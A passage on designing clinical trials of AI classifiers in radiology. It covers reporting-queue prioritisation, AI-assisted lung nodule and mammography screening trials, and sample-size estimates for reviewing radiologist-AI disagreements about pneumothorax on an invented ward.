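In the English study, Woznitza and colleagues randomly assigned days on which the AI moved suspicious radiographs to the front of the reporting queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to diagnosis, the time to treatment and the stage of the cancers did not differ significantly. The researchers think hospitals lacked the capacity to arrange the next steps any faster. For the same reason, correcting a report might not get a patient treated any sooner, so a trial of referral has to measure when patients get treatment.

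That trial tested the order of reading, not the review of disagreements. The AI's output was available on all days, so the trial also can't show whether using AI is better than not using it. Researchers testing referral would have to decide whether the radiologist in "ordinary practice" can see the classifier's output, because referral will probably find fewer errors if she can.

Finding more abnormalities isn't necessarily a benefit either. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) describes a randomised trial in people without symptoms who had arranged their own health checks. Readers using AI found nodules in 52.9% of participants, compared with 32.6% for readers without it, and recommended more follow-up scans. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up. A trial on the ward should therefore count extra CT scans,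 unnecessary chest drains and complications, as well as the reviewers' time.

The main outcome should include errors that both signals missed. Interval cancers are a good example from breast screening. They appear after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, and they count whether a radiologist, an AI or both missed them. A Swedish trial with 105,915 participants, summarised in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. This showed that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. For the ward, an equivalent outcome would be a pneumothorax that needed emergency treatment after staff had considered the patient clear.

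Randomising individual disagreements would be efficient but hard to justify, because staff would leave half of the patients unreviewed despite knowing that the AI had flagged a possible pneumothorax. Randomising days or wards, with the classifier off in the control group, is more acceptable. Researchers can run the classifier on the stored images after the trial to identify the control patients who would have had a disagreement. They should still compare all patients in both groups, because radiologists who know that a check exists may read less carefully, which could harm patients who are never referred.

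Such a trial would have to be large. On the invented ward with shared errors, reports miss a pneumothorax in 2.5% of patients, and a perfect review of every disagreement would reduce that to 0.6%. About 660 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one missed pneumothorax in ten leads to an emergency, detecting the difference in emergencies would take about 6,700 patients in each group. It would take more if the researchers randomise by day. At 100 patients a week, one ward would need more than two and a half years to enrol that many, so several hospitals would have to run the trial together.
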